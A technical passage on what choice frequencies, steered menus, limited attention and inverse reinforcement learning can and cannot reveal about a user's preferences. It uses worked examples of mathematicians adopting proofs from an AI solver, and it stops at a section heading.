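Lotteries would separate Fishburn's two populations because a single choice between them depends on both of a person's tastes. For simplicity, this example assumes that each person's preference between *a* and *b* is as strong as her preference between *c* and *d*, and that neither is very weak. Everyone chooses between a lottery with an even chance of *a* or *c* and one with a 51 per cent chance of *b* and a 49 per cent chance of *d*. In the first population, each person's two tastes favour the same lottery and outweigh the second lottery's extra percentage point of prose, so half take each lottery. In the second population, the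 two tastes cancel out, so everyone takes the second lottery for its extra percentage point of prose.

The result assumes expected utility, which people violate in well-known experiments. Lin finds that uniqueness survives if the model adds one parameter for aversion to disappointment. It fails under some other modest extensions. Under weighted expected utility, for example, it holds with three possible prizes but not with four. A more basic problem is that adoption logs don't include the odds a user had in mind, even when she faces a gamble, such as choosing between a safe proof strategy and a bold one.

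Pooled data can also fail to show how many people are choosing by habit. In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) show that when we know only which options each type might choose, the choice shares from a single menu can reveal the mix of types in a population only if every type can be paired with a different option that it sometimes takes. If the solver always lists the short proof first, users who want brevity and users who take the top item both always choose that proof. The two types can't be paired with different options, so the proof's share doesn't show how many users of each type there are. Kops and colleagues also show that observing several occasions of choice makes identification easier.

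### When the menu depends on the person

So far, we have assumed that each menu goes to a representative sample of the population. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, argues that the theory of choice frequencies has implicitly relied on this assumption, as if menus were assigned in a randomised trial. He uses an example about food delivery to show what happens when the assumption fails.

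A platform lists a sushi restaurant *a* and a pizzeria *b*, and an expensive sushi restaurant *c* has just joined. Half of the users, the sushi lovers, rank them *a* > *b* > *c*, and the other half, the pizza lovers, rank them *b* > *a* > *c*, so nobody will order from *c* while the others are available. The platform promotes *c* to the people most likely to want sushi, so it shows {*a*, *b*, *c*} to 90 per cent of the sushi lovers and {*a*, *b*} to the other 10 per cent. For pizza lovers, the percentages are reversed. Each menu therefore reaches half of the users, but nine in ten of those who see *c* are sushi lovers. In the log, people choose *a* 10 per cent of the time from {*a*, *b*} and 90 per cent from {*a*, *b*, *c*}.

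Every user would order the same meal from either menu, so *c* has no effect on anybody. But an analyst could easily misread the pooled records as showing a decoy effect, in which an overpriced sushi restaurant makes the ordinary one look attractive.

Wang proves that no choice data of this kind can show that people are irrational. The observed frequencies could always come from rational people who each chose the option they rank above everything else, if the system showed each menu to as many people with each favorite as the data require. Tomlinson and colleagues proved a similar result in 2021 for mixtures of people who each follow the logit formula.

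The theorem applies to records that do not link choices by person. If one user orders from *a* when the menu is {*a*, *b*, *c*} and from *b* when it is {*a*, *b*}, no single fixed ranking can explain both choices, however the system selects the menus.

Tomlinson and colleagues found signs of the problem in data that other researchers had used to study how menus influence choice. Two of the datasets come from surveys of how San Francisco residents travelled to work and to the shops. A model fit these data much better when each option's value could depend on the other options on the menu. Once the model also included facts about the travellers, that improvement was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08 for work and 0.36 for shopping). This happened because whoever compiled the data had filled in the menus from the travellers' answers, counting driving as an option, for example, only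 for people with a licence and a car in the household.

### What a steered record still reveals

Wang's theorem does not make steered records worthless. They can still limit the answer to a hypothetical question: what share of the whole population would choose *a* from a given menu if everyone saw it? To find the limits, the analyst needs to know how often each menu appeared as well as what people chose from it. In the delivery example, the figures as percentages of all users are:

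| Menu shown | Chose *a* | Chose *b* | Chose *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*, *b*} | 5 | 45 | not offered |
| {*a*, *b*, *c*} | 45 | 5 | 0 |

Between 45 and 50 per cent of people would choose *a* from {*a*, *b*, *c*}. The lower bound is the 45 per cent who did choose *a* from that menu. The 50 per cent who chose *b* from either menu could have chosen *a*, so they would not choose *a* from the larger menu. The remaining 5 per cent chose *a* from {*a*, *b*}. They prefer *a* to *b*, but they never saw *c* and might like it better, so they count only towards the upper bound.

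The answer is exact for the smaller menu. Everyone had both *a* and *b* on the menu and chose one of them, so 50 per cent prefer *a* to *b*. Adding *c* cannot raise the share choosing *a* above 50 per cent, so the apparent decoy effect disappears without any assumption about how the platform chose its menus.

The same reasoning works in general. Write *d*(*B*, *x*) for the fraction of all users who saw menu *B* and chose *x*. The share that would choose *a* from menu *A* is

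- at least the sum of *d*(*B*, *a*) over all menus *B* that contain everything in *A*;
- at most 1 minus the sum of *d*(*B*, *x*) over all menus *B* that contain *a* and all rivals *x* that belong to both *A* and *B*.

Wang shows that these bounds are sharp, meaning that some population of rational choosers fits the data at every point in the interval, including the ends. A narrower interval would require further assumptions. The bounds can also reveal the steering. Between 90 per cent (45/50) and 100 per cent (45/45) of the people who would choose *a* from {*a*, *b*, *c*} must have seen that menu, whereas random assignment would have shown it to half of them.

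To get exact answers, Wang needs records from several markets and two assumptions about the platform. The platform must use the same rule for assigning menus in every market, and everyone who would choose the same option from a menu must have the same positive probability of seeing it. Let *g*_a be the probability that someone who would choose *a* from {*a*, *b*} sees that menu, and *g*_b the same for *b*. If 5 per cent of users in a market saw {*a*, *b*} and chose *a*, then the share who would choose *a* is 0.05/*g*_a. The shares for *a* and *b* must add up to 1, which gives one equation per market.

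In Wang's second market, 6 per cent of users saw {*a*, *b*} and chose *a*, and 36 per cent saw it and chose *b*. The two equations are

0.05/*g*_a + 0.45/*g*_b = 1 and 0.06/*g*_a + 0.36/*g*_b = 1.

The equations' only solution is *g*_a = 0.1 and *g*_b = 0.9, the platform's true rule. In the second market, 60 per cent of people prefer *a* (0.06/0.1). A menu of three options needs three markets, and tastes must differ enough between markets for the equations to be independent. Any additional market provides a test, because its equation must agree with the solution from the others.

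### When the solver writes the options

Suppose a generative solver shows each of 1,000 users three proofs that nobody else sees, and one user adopts one of them. Wang's bounds on the share of all 1,000 who would adopt that proof from the same menu are correct but nearly useless. The lower bound is 0.1 per cent, because one user adopted it, and the upper bound is 100 per cent, because nobody else had the chance to reject it.

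The analyst can narrow the bounds by grouping outputs, for example by treating all short proofs as one option and all constructive proofs as another. This assumes that users rank the groups and do not care which member of a group they get. Suppose the solver offers both kinds in 40 per cent of sessions, mostly to users predicted to want a constructive proof, and only a short proof in the rest. When offered both, 70 per cent of users take the constructive one. By Wang's bounds, the share of all users who prefer constructive proofs is between 0.4 × 0.7 = 28 per cent and 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 88 per cent. The 70 per cent figure cannot be applied to all users because the solver selected who was offered both. The sessions with only a short proof provide no evidence of preference, since those users had no alternative.

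Wang's conditions for an exact answer look hard to meet here. One solver may well serve several universities with different tastes, which would provide the markets. But a solver writes its options in response to the query and perhaps the user's history, and the query and history reveal more about the user than which proof she would pick. A student who adopts short proofs because she can follow them will word her queries differently from an expert who adopts them to save space, so the solver will offer them different menus. Developers also retrain their systems on past adoptions, so the rule that generates the menus changes as the record grows. Wang leaves for future work the case where menus respond to earlier choices.

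Unlike an outside analyst, a company that runs the solver can record how it made each menu. Tomlinson and colleagues use such information to weight each choice by one over the probability that a user with the same characteristics would see that menu. In the delivery example, suppose the platform's order histories identify the sushi lovers. The 5 per cent of users who like sushi and saw {*a*, *b*} had a one-in-ten chance of seeing it, so each counts ten times and together they count as 50. The 45 per cent who like pizza and saw {*a*, *b*} had a nine-in-ten chance, so they also count as 50. The weighted share of *a* is half, which is correct. The method requires a record of everything about the user that influenced her menu, and every kind of user must have had some chance of seeing every menu. If the solver never writes constructive proofs for engineers, for example, the company has no choices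 by engineers from menus that include such proofs, and so has nothing to weight.

Tomlinson and colleagues also applied this correction to hotel bookings on Expedia, where it greatly reduced the models' initially high estimate of how much users cared about price. They explain that Expedia already shows people hotels that suit them, so price is the main remaining difference and people take the cheapest. They had no bookings from randomly chosen menus to check this against. If they are right, the goals that a solver serves best would be hard to detect from users' choices. For example, if a mathematician insists on constructive proofs and is shown only those, she will choose among them by length, and her choices will show a preference for short proofs but not for constructive ones.

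The company could avoid the problem by sometimes showing random menus, whose options are generated for a query without using anything it knows about the user. The people who saw each such menu would then be a fair sample of those who ask that query, but some of them would get worse proofs as a result.

### Options that people never consider

The options a person considers may also differ from those on the screen. In *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (2016), Caplin credits a 1960 paper by Block and Marschak with the observation that ordinary choice data mix up what people value with what they perceive. In *Revealed Attention* (2012), Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay describe someone who picks the best result on the first page of a web search when she would have preferred one on the second. If an analyst places no limits on what people may overlook, any preferences fit any choices, because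 people may have noticed only the options they chose.

Masatlioglu and colleagues make progress by assuming that removing an option a person has not noticed does not change which others she notices. Suppose the solver lists proofs B, A and C in that order, and the mathematician adopts A. When the solver leaves B out, she adopts C. Under standard theory, this is inconsistent, since A was still available. Under their assumption, the change shows that she had noticed B, and because she chose A anyway, she prefers A to B. This pattern could arise if she reads only the first two proofs. Removing B moves C into second place, so she reads it and prefers it to A.

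Lecture slides from Columbia University point out that under limited attention of this kind, choices without any inconsistency reveal no preferences. An observer who assumes full attention, by contrast, learns most from someone whose choices are always consistent.

Choice frequencies can reveal more. In *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, Manzini and Mariotti (2014) assume that a person notices each option with its own fixed probability and chooses the one she likes best among those she notices, or nothing if she notices none. Suppose she prefers A to B but notices A only 30 per cent of the time and B 90 per cent of the time. When both are on the menu, she chooses A in 30 per cent of sessions and B in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 per cent, so she chooses B about twice as often even though she prefers A.

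Removing each option in turn reveals the user's ranking. Without A, she adopts B in 90 per cent of sessions instead of 63. Without B, she still adopts A in 30 per cent, because she already chose A whenever she noticed it. Manzini and Mariotti prove that such data determine both the ranking and the probabilities of noticing each option. To apply their result, a log would have to include the sessions in which she adopted nothing. Her chance of noticing an option also could not depend on the other options, which is doubtful for anyone who reads a list from the top. Wang adds that research on limited attention also assumes that menus do not depend on preferences. If the solver drops B mainly for users who dislike it, comparing sessions with and without B means comparing different groups of users.

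*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) drops most of these restrictions. It allows the options people consider to depend on their preferences in any way, and assumes only that each person considers at least a certain number of options. With these weaker assumptions, the method generally yields a set of possible preferences instead of a single answer.

### Assuming the wrong menu

An observer who assumes a particular menu may draw false conclusions about what a person wants. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

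A similar mistake with proofs shows how strong the false evidence can be. A solver drafts proofs of 3, 6 and 12 pages and logs them as the menu. The two shorter drafts then fail an automatic check, and the solver replaces them with a 15-page proof but doesn't update the log. The mathematician, who dislikes length, sees only the 12-page and 15-page proofs and chooses the shorter one. An observer compares two hypotheses, that each page lowers a proof's value to her by 0.5 and that each page raises it by 0.5, with noise of 1 in both cases. By the logit formula, the probability of her choice from the true menu is 82 per cent under the first hypothesis and 18 per cent under the second, so the choice favours the first, correct hypothesis by about 4.5 to 1. With the logged menu, the observer would calculate 0.9 per cent and 94 per cent, and the same choice would favour the second hypothesis by about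 105 to 1.

Freedman and colleagues studied such errors in simulations. A simulated person chose the best path she could across a grid containing lava, and a robot inferred from her choice how she felt about lava and long journeys. The robot was sometimes wrong about which paths had been open to her. The researchers measured regret, the value lost when the robot planned its own route after inferring her preferences using the wrong set of paths instead of the right one. The median regret was zero for every type of error, so a wrong menu often made no difference.

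The exception combined two mistakes. The robot wrongly assumed that the best path had been available to the person, and each of them considered some paths that the other did not. Mean regret was 2.06, compared with 0.23 in the next worst case, and reached 24.7 in one trial. In the worst cases, the person had picked the best of a bad set of paths, and that path was also the worst of those the robot thought she had. The robot inferred that she liked lava and long journeys, when she wanted to avoid both.

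Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options, because this makes the worst type of error less likely. The peanut example shows a drawback of this advice, since the robot wrongly included a packet that the shopper had not noticed. The simulations were also simple. The simulated person always chose perfectly from the paths she had, and in the main experiment the researchers drew the sets of paths at random instead of modelling what people tend to overlook.

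Unlike the robot, a solver can log exactly which outputs appeared on the screen and in what order, but it still has to guess which of them the user read and what else she could have used. The robot can detect some errors in its assumed menu when it observes a choice that the menu excluded. An adoption log rarely reveals such errors, because if a mathematician ignores all the proofs offered and uses one from a textbook, the log shows only a session with no adoption.

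## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers from a rational chooser

People adopt outputs in order to do something with them, but so far we have treated each choice from a menu as an isolated event. The mathematician pastes a lemma into her paper so that she can prove a theorem next week, and her choice depends both on how much she likes the proof and on what she expects it to lead to.

Inverse reinforcement learning deals with sequences of this kind. Its basic theorems assume that the data are unlimited, that the analyst knows what each action leads to, and that the chooser turns goals into choices by a known rule. Any ambiguity that remains under these favorable assumptions will also affect a real log.

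### Choices with consequences

Researchers describe such sequences with a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Everything except the reward function makes up the environment. The discount factor gives later rewards less weight, so that rewards of *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on have the return

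*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

In an adoption log, the states might be "reading a proposed proof" and "holding an adopted proof", and the actions might be "adopt", "decline", "use" and "discard". A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

The value of an action, usually written *Q*, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′).

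Here *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and *V*(*s*′) is the person's expected return from *s*′ onwards if she keeps choosing well. A rational person takes the action with the highest *Q*. The analyst can therefore learn from her choices how the *Q* values of different actions compare, and then has to infer the rewards that contribute to those values.

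### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Given an environment and a policy that is optimal in it, which reward functions would make that policy optimal? Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the answer for rewards that depend only on the state. Write *R* for the list of rewards, *P*_π for the matrix of transition probabilities under the person's policy, and *P*ₐ for the matrix if she always took action *a*. Her policy is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

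(*P*_π − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

The term (*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* lists the value of each state under her policy. The inequality therefore requires that her policy's action lead to a next state worth at least as much, on average, as any other action would. These conditions are linear in *R*, so a computer can easily describe the whole set of rewards that satisfy them.

The set of reward functions that fit a person's choices always contains *R* = 0. Ng and Russell noticed that if every state has the same reward, any policy is optimal. Every log of which AI outputs a person adopted is therefore consistent with her not caring about anything.

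Ng and Russell responded by preferring rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. A rule like this picks out one answer by adding an assumption. Rawat and Rust report a later result by Ramachandran and Amir that the maximum-margin rule amounts to a prior belief that most rewards are close to zero.

Amin and Singh instead separate two sources of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity remains no matter what the analyst observes. It includes the constant reward and changes of unit. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Experimental ambiguity arises when two reward functions lead to different behaviour in some environment but not in the one the analyst observed. Amin and Singh consider representational ambiguity superficial, since an agent does not care whether its rewards are in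 dollars or cents. They are right when the aim is to predict one person's decisions. Experimental ambiguity is more serious because it can hide the difference between a goal and a means to it.

### Valuing an output or what it leads to

Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the mathematician always uses a proof one step after adopting it. If she gets a reward of 0 for adopting and 10 for using, her return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as if she gets 9 for adopting and 0 for using. She values what the proof leads to in the first case and the proof itself in the second, but her choices are the same.

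One might hope to separate the two by giving her a chance to discard the proof. Someone who cares only about adopting would be as happy to discard it as to use it, so a log of later use would rule her out. But a slightly different reward function survives:

| | She values what the proof leads to | She values the proof itself and hates to discard it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for adopting | 0 | 9 |
| Reward for using | 10 | 0 |
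| Reward for discarding | 0 | −10 |
| Return from adopting, then using | 9 | 9 |
| Return from adopting, then discarding | 0 | 0 |
| Return from declining | 0 | 0 |

The two columns agree on the return from every course of action, so they predict the same behaviour at both steps.

This is an instance of potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it for rewards that may depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each state, with 0 for states in which the sequence has ended, and set

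*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

In the example, Φ is 10 when the mathematician holds an adopted proof and 0 otherwise. She gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 when she enters that state and loses 10 when she leaves it, however she leaves. Over a whole sequence, each gain cancels the next loss after discounting, so the return changes only by −Φ of the starting state. That amount is the same whatever she does from there, so her best choice does not change.

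### When a record is sufficient for a use

An analyst may not need to resolve this ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function *f* that turns a reward function into the unlimited data it would generate. They treat a use as another function, *g*, which turns a reward function into the result that somebody wants, such as an optimal policy. The data are sufficient for the use if

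*f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂)

for every pair of reward functions. In other words, whenever the data cannot separate two reward functions, both must give the same result. It also follows that if two reward functions already agree on some intermediate quantity, such as *Q*, then nothing that the analyst computes from that quantity can separate them.

Skalse and colleagues prove exactly which changes to the reward function leave the data the same for several kinds of data. For noiseless comparisons of fragments, they prove only upper and lower limits on the set of such changes.

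| Unlimited data of this kind | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that takes every optimal action at least sometimes | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in each state |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that preserve the average |
| Boltzmann-noisy comparisons of complete sequences | Potential shaping with equal Φ in all starting states, and rewards in situations that never arise |
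| Boltzmann-noisy comparisons of any fragments of sequences | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of any fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions and the scale of all rewards; in some environments, everything except the rewards' order and which of them are zero |

An optimal policy reveals very little about a person's rewards. An analyst can give each state any value Ψ(*s*), then choose rewards so that the optimal actions achieve exactly that value on average and all others fall short by any positive amount. The requirement that the person sometimes takes every optimal action lets the analyst infer that an action the person never takes is worse. Without this requirement, the zero reward function fits again.

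We can learn more about a person's reward from a Boltzmann-rational policy than from an optimal one, because the person chooses an action less often the worse it is. But potential shaping of the reward doesn't change the policy, so we can't tell from it whether the mathematician values proofs or what she does with them.

Comparisons of fragments do better because they can isolate a single step. If σ is the scale of the noise and a person prefers one step to an empty fragment with probability *P*, the reward for that step is σ ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). For the mathematician, this means asking whether she would want to adopt a proof if nothing followed from it. An adoption log contains no such comparisons, because when she adopts a proof she also chooses everything she expects to come after it. The log therefore belongs in the row for policies.

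Real logs contain sequences of actions rather than policies, which adds some ambiguity. A Boltzmann-rational chooser tries every action eventually, so her sequences reveal her policy in every state she can reach but carry no information about rewards elsewhere. An optimal chooser may also avoid states she could reach, and her sequences then carry much less information about the rewards there.

Even so, Skalse and colleagues find that most data sources are sufficient for computing an optimal policy in the environment that produced the data. As long as the environment stayed the same, a solver could learn to make the mathematician's adoption decisions for her without learning whether she wanted proofs or theorems.

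The theorems assume unlimited data, but learning what the data can reveal about a reward may not take many observations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of observed sequences. Four times as many sequences therefore halve the error. Their error measure ignores differences that leave behaviour unchanged, so the result does not help resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping.

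### Why noise reveals strength of preference

Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. Suppose the mathematician chooses A over B in 73 per cent of comparisons and C over D in 88 per cent. If she is Boltzmann-rational with σ = 1, the logit formula gives a gap in value of about 1 between A and B and about 2 between C and D. If she never made mistakes, both figures would be 100 per cent and the analyst would learn only which option in each pair she ranks higher.

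That order may not be enough to act on. Suppose a full proof is worth 10 to her and no proof is worth 0. A solver can either produce a partial proof for certain or attempt a full one with an even chance of producing nothing. The attempt is worth 5 on average, so it is the better choice if she values a partial proof at 1 and the worse choice if she values it at 9. Her noiseless comparisons of the three outcomes would be the same in both cases.

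Noiseless choices can also sometimes reveal how strong a preference is. If she is exactly indifferent between one constructive proof now and two ordinary proofs in successive steps, the constructive proof is worth 1 + γ ordinary ones to her. Skalse and colleagues also show that choices between gambles over whole sequences determine the relative strengths of preferences.

What an analyst can infer from noisy comparisons depends on the assumed form of the noise. Suppose that the mathematician instead misclicks in 10 per cent of comparisons, however far apart the options are. Her error rate then does not depend on how strongly she prefers the better option, but an analyst who assumed Boltzmann noise would calculate a gap of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 for every pair. Detecting this mistake requires at least three options. If A beats B and B beats C with odds of 9 to 1, Boltzmann noise implies that A beats C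 with odds of 81 to 1, or in about 99 per cent of comparisons, whereas she would choose A in only 90 per cent.

The theorems also assume that σ is known. An analyst who has to guess it can recover only ratios of gaps, for the same reason as in the logit formula.

### When the environment changes

Sufficiency for one environment does not carry over to another. Suppose that the mathematician submits adopted proofs to a journal that accepts half of them. Three reward functions give submission the same average reward of 5:

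| Reward for acceptance | Reward for rejection | Average if the journal accepts 50% | Average if the journal accepts 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −10 | 20 | 5 | −7 |

Her decisions to submit depend only on the average reward, so they are consistent with her wanting acceptance, wanting rejection or not caring. If the journal begins to accept 90 per cent of proofs, the average reward will be different in each of these three cases. An analyst could get any average under the new odds by choosing other pairs of rewards that average 5 under the old ones.

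Skalse and colleagues prove this in general in Theorem 4.2. For any true reward function, any two sets of transition probabilities and any target values, some reward function is indistinguishable from the true one in the old environment and yields exactly the target values in the new one, for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. The result covers all data computable from *Q*, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies.

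We know enough about people to rule out the idea that the mathematician submits papers hoping for rejection, but a solver with no model of people has no grounds for ruling it out.

The theorem relies on rewards that can depend on the outcome of an action. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, nothing can be shifted between outcomes, and the ambiguity from Boltzmann-rational policies reduces to potential shaping. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping can still lead to different choices when the environment changes. In the earlier example, one person gets 0 for adopting a proof and 10 for using it, while her rival gets 9 for adopting and 0 for using. If writing their own proof is worth 6 to each of them, both adopt the solver's proof, which is worth 9 to each. Suppose the company then begins to withdraw half of all adopted proofs before anybody can use them, because they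 fail a late check. Adopting is now worth only 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 to the first person, so she writes her own proof. Her rival still gets 9 for adopting and keeps adopting.

### The same limits in dynamic discrete choice

Economists reached similar conclusions in work on dynamic discrete choice, which infers preferences from sequences of decisions. In their models, the utility of each option varies randomly at each step, and people always take the option that is best for them at the time. In the closest models from computer science, the person deliberately randomises because she gets a bonus for the entropy, or unpredictability, of her choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with suitable settings the two models predict exactly the same behaviour. If the mathematician occasionally chooses a longer proof, we cannot tell from the log whether she had a reason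 for it that day or picked it at random.

Rawat and Rust trace the negative result on identification to several papers, including Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). As with single menus, choice probabilities determine only differences, here between the *Q* values of the actions in a state. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the data supply only 2 independent numbers per state, or 20 in all. That leaves 10 numbers undetermined, one for each state, and these are the values of Φ. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving that nothing else is missing if the discount factor and transition probabilities are known, because two state-and-action reward functions then produce the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by potential shaping.

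The usual way to fill the gap is to assume that the reward for one action in each state is known. Economists call that action an anchor action.

A small example shows how an anchor works. Suppose that the mathematician adopts a proof in 80 per cent of sessions and uses 90 per cent of those she adopts. Let σ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose that declining is worth 0. Her choices then give two differences:

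- Using a proof is worth ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.197 more than discarding it.
- Adopting a proof, including what follows, is worth ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.386 more than declining it.

If discarding is worth 0, using is worth 2.197. In this model, the value of a state equals the *Q* value of any action in it minus the logarithm of that action's probability, so holding an adopted proof is worth 0 − ln 0.1 ≈ 2.303. Discounted by one step, this adds 2.072 to the value of adopting. The total value of adopting is 1.386, so its immediate reward must be 1.386 − 2.072 ≈ −0.69.

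Suppose instead that she dislikes waste and discarding is worth −1. The same data now give different answers:

| | Discarding is worth 0 | Discarding is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for using | 2.20 | 1.20 |
| Reward for adopting | −0.69 | 0.21 |
| Predicted adoption rate if the company withdraws half of adopted proofs | 59% | 69% |

With one anchor, she finds adopting a proof a chore but does it so she can use the proof, while with the other she mildly enjoys adopting it. Both anchors fit the log perfectly, but they imply different responses to withdrawals.

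Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". Kang's description is fair if the model is only used to describe behaviour in the observed environment, since any anchor fits that behaviour equally well. Rawat and Rust's warning applies when someone reads the rewards as the person's goals or uses them to predict behaviour in a new environment.

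The obvious candidate for an anchor in an adoption log is adopting nothing. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction that uses a similar anchor, setting the reward for giving up on a story to zero. But when the mathematician declines a proof, she may look in a textbook, ask a colleague or abandon the lemma, and the value of these alternatives to her varies from problem to problem.

Some computer scientists avoid the anchor by assuming that rewards depend only on the state. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that Fu and colleagues published in 2018, trains one network to represent the reward and another to absorb the shaping term. In one of their simulations, a four-legged robot "ant" lost the use of two legs after training. A policy that imitated the original behaviour failed completely, but with the learnt reward the ant developed a new crawling gait. Kang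 shows that the method's guarantee also requires actions to have deterministic outcomes, the states to be suitably connected, and the training to converge exactly. The ambiguity returns if any of these conditions fails.

### Observing a person in several environments

An analyst could change the environment and observe the new choices instead of assuming an anchor. In the last example, the company could withdraw half of adopted proofs for a while. An adoption rate of 59 per cent would indicate that discarding is worth 0, and 69 per cent that it is worth −1. Each possible value implies a different rate, so the new data would identify the value. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a general result of this kind in 2021. According to Rawat and Rust's summary, choices in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities identify the rewards up to a constant.

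Resolving this ambiguity requires changing the consequences of an action. Adding, removing or shuffling the options on a menu does not help, because potential shaping changes the *Q* value of every option in a state by the same amount. Random menus therefore do not resolve the ambiguity, although they would deal with the problem of a solver steering its own record.

Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can choose the environments. If the experimenter can set any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions, a small, logarithmic number of experiments removes all the experimental ambiguity, leaving only the units and the constant reward. If only certain environments are available, they show that picking the most informative one at each step does nearly as well as the best possible selection. Their results assume that rewards depend only on the state and that the person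 always behaves optimally.

Rewards that depend on outcomes are harder to identify. Suppose the mathematician gets 9 for ending up with a proof in hand, rather than for adopting it, and loses 10 whenever she gives one up without using it. When the company withdraws a proof immediately, she never gets the 9, so adopting is worth 4.5 to her, the same as it is to someone who cares only about use. This kind of potential shaping preserves optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

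A different discount factor would distinguish the two. At γ = 0.5, adopting and then using a proof is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the person who values use, but still 9 to the one who values having it. Rawat and Rust cite work by Yao and colleagues (2024) showing that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both rewards and discount factors. For adoption data, that might mean comparing mathematicians who face a deadline tomorrow with others who have a year, which would work only if both groups wanted the same things.

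An analyst who experiments on the environment must also assume that people know what has changed. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that a person's beliefs about the consequences of her actions match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and the withdrawal experiment shows why. If the mathematician has not noticed that half of her adopted proofs disappear, she will go on adopting 80 per cent of proofs. An analyst who assumes that she knows will conclude that holding a proof is worth nothing to her and that she adopts proofs only for the sake of adopting them.

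When the reward is known, the same reasoning can recover beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer from where players served how they thought each direction affected their chances. The rules of tennis make that reward a reasonable assumption. For the mathematician, both the reward and the belief are unknown, and a steady adoption rate of 80 per cent fits many combinations of the two.

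## What can be recovered when the chooser's rationality is unknown

The theorems about rewards assume that the analyst knows how the person turns goals into choices. An analyst with an adoption log usually knows neither this rule nor the goals, but might still hope to learn both together from enough behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that favoring simple explanations is not enough to recover an agent's preferences when its rationality is unknown. Their argument combines a one-line proof with a conjecture that is open to serious objections.

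### A person as a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents her goals, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner is their version of a chooser model, and it contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. Her policy is π = *p*(*R*). The analyst knows π and tries to infer *p* and *R*, but any pair that produces π is compatible with her behaviour.

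Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. So if we know nothing about a mathematician's rationality, her always choosing the shortest proof is compatible with any goal, even a preference for long proofs.

The theorem also shows that for any planner, and any policy that planner can produce, there is a reward function that leads the planner to produce that policy. An analyst who assumes the wrong planner may therefore see no sign of the error, because some reward function may still fit the policy perfectly.

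Three compatible pairs are especially easy to build, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. For the mathematician who always adopts the shortest proof, they are as follows:

| Planner | Reward | What she is like | What a solver serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns "adopt the shortest proof" whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She acts from habit and wants nothing | Anything, since all outcomes are worth the same |
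| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for adopting the shortest proof, 0 for any other action | She wants only to do what she already does | Keep her adopting the shortest proof |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for adopting the shortest proof, 0 for any other action | She hates adopting the shortest proof and always does what she hates most | Stop her from adopting the shortest proof |

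The greedy pair's reward function copies her entire policy, so whatever she does counts as what she wanted and nothing counts as a mistake. This looks harmless when she chooses short proofs, since many mathematicians do like them. But if she also rejects every proof in unfamiliar notation because she wrongly suspects a gap, the reward function gives her 1 for each rejection.

### Why watching her longer does not help

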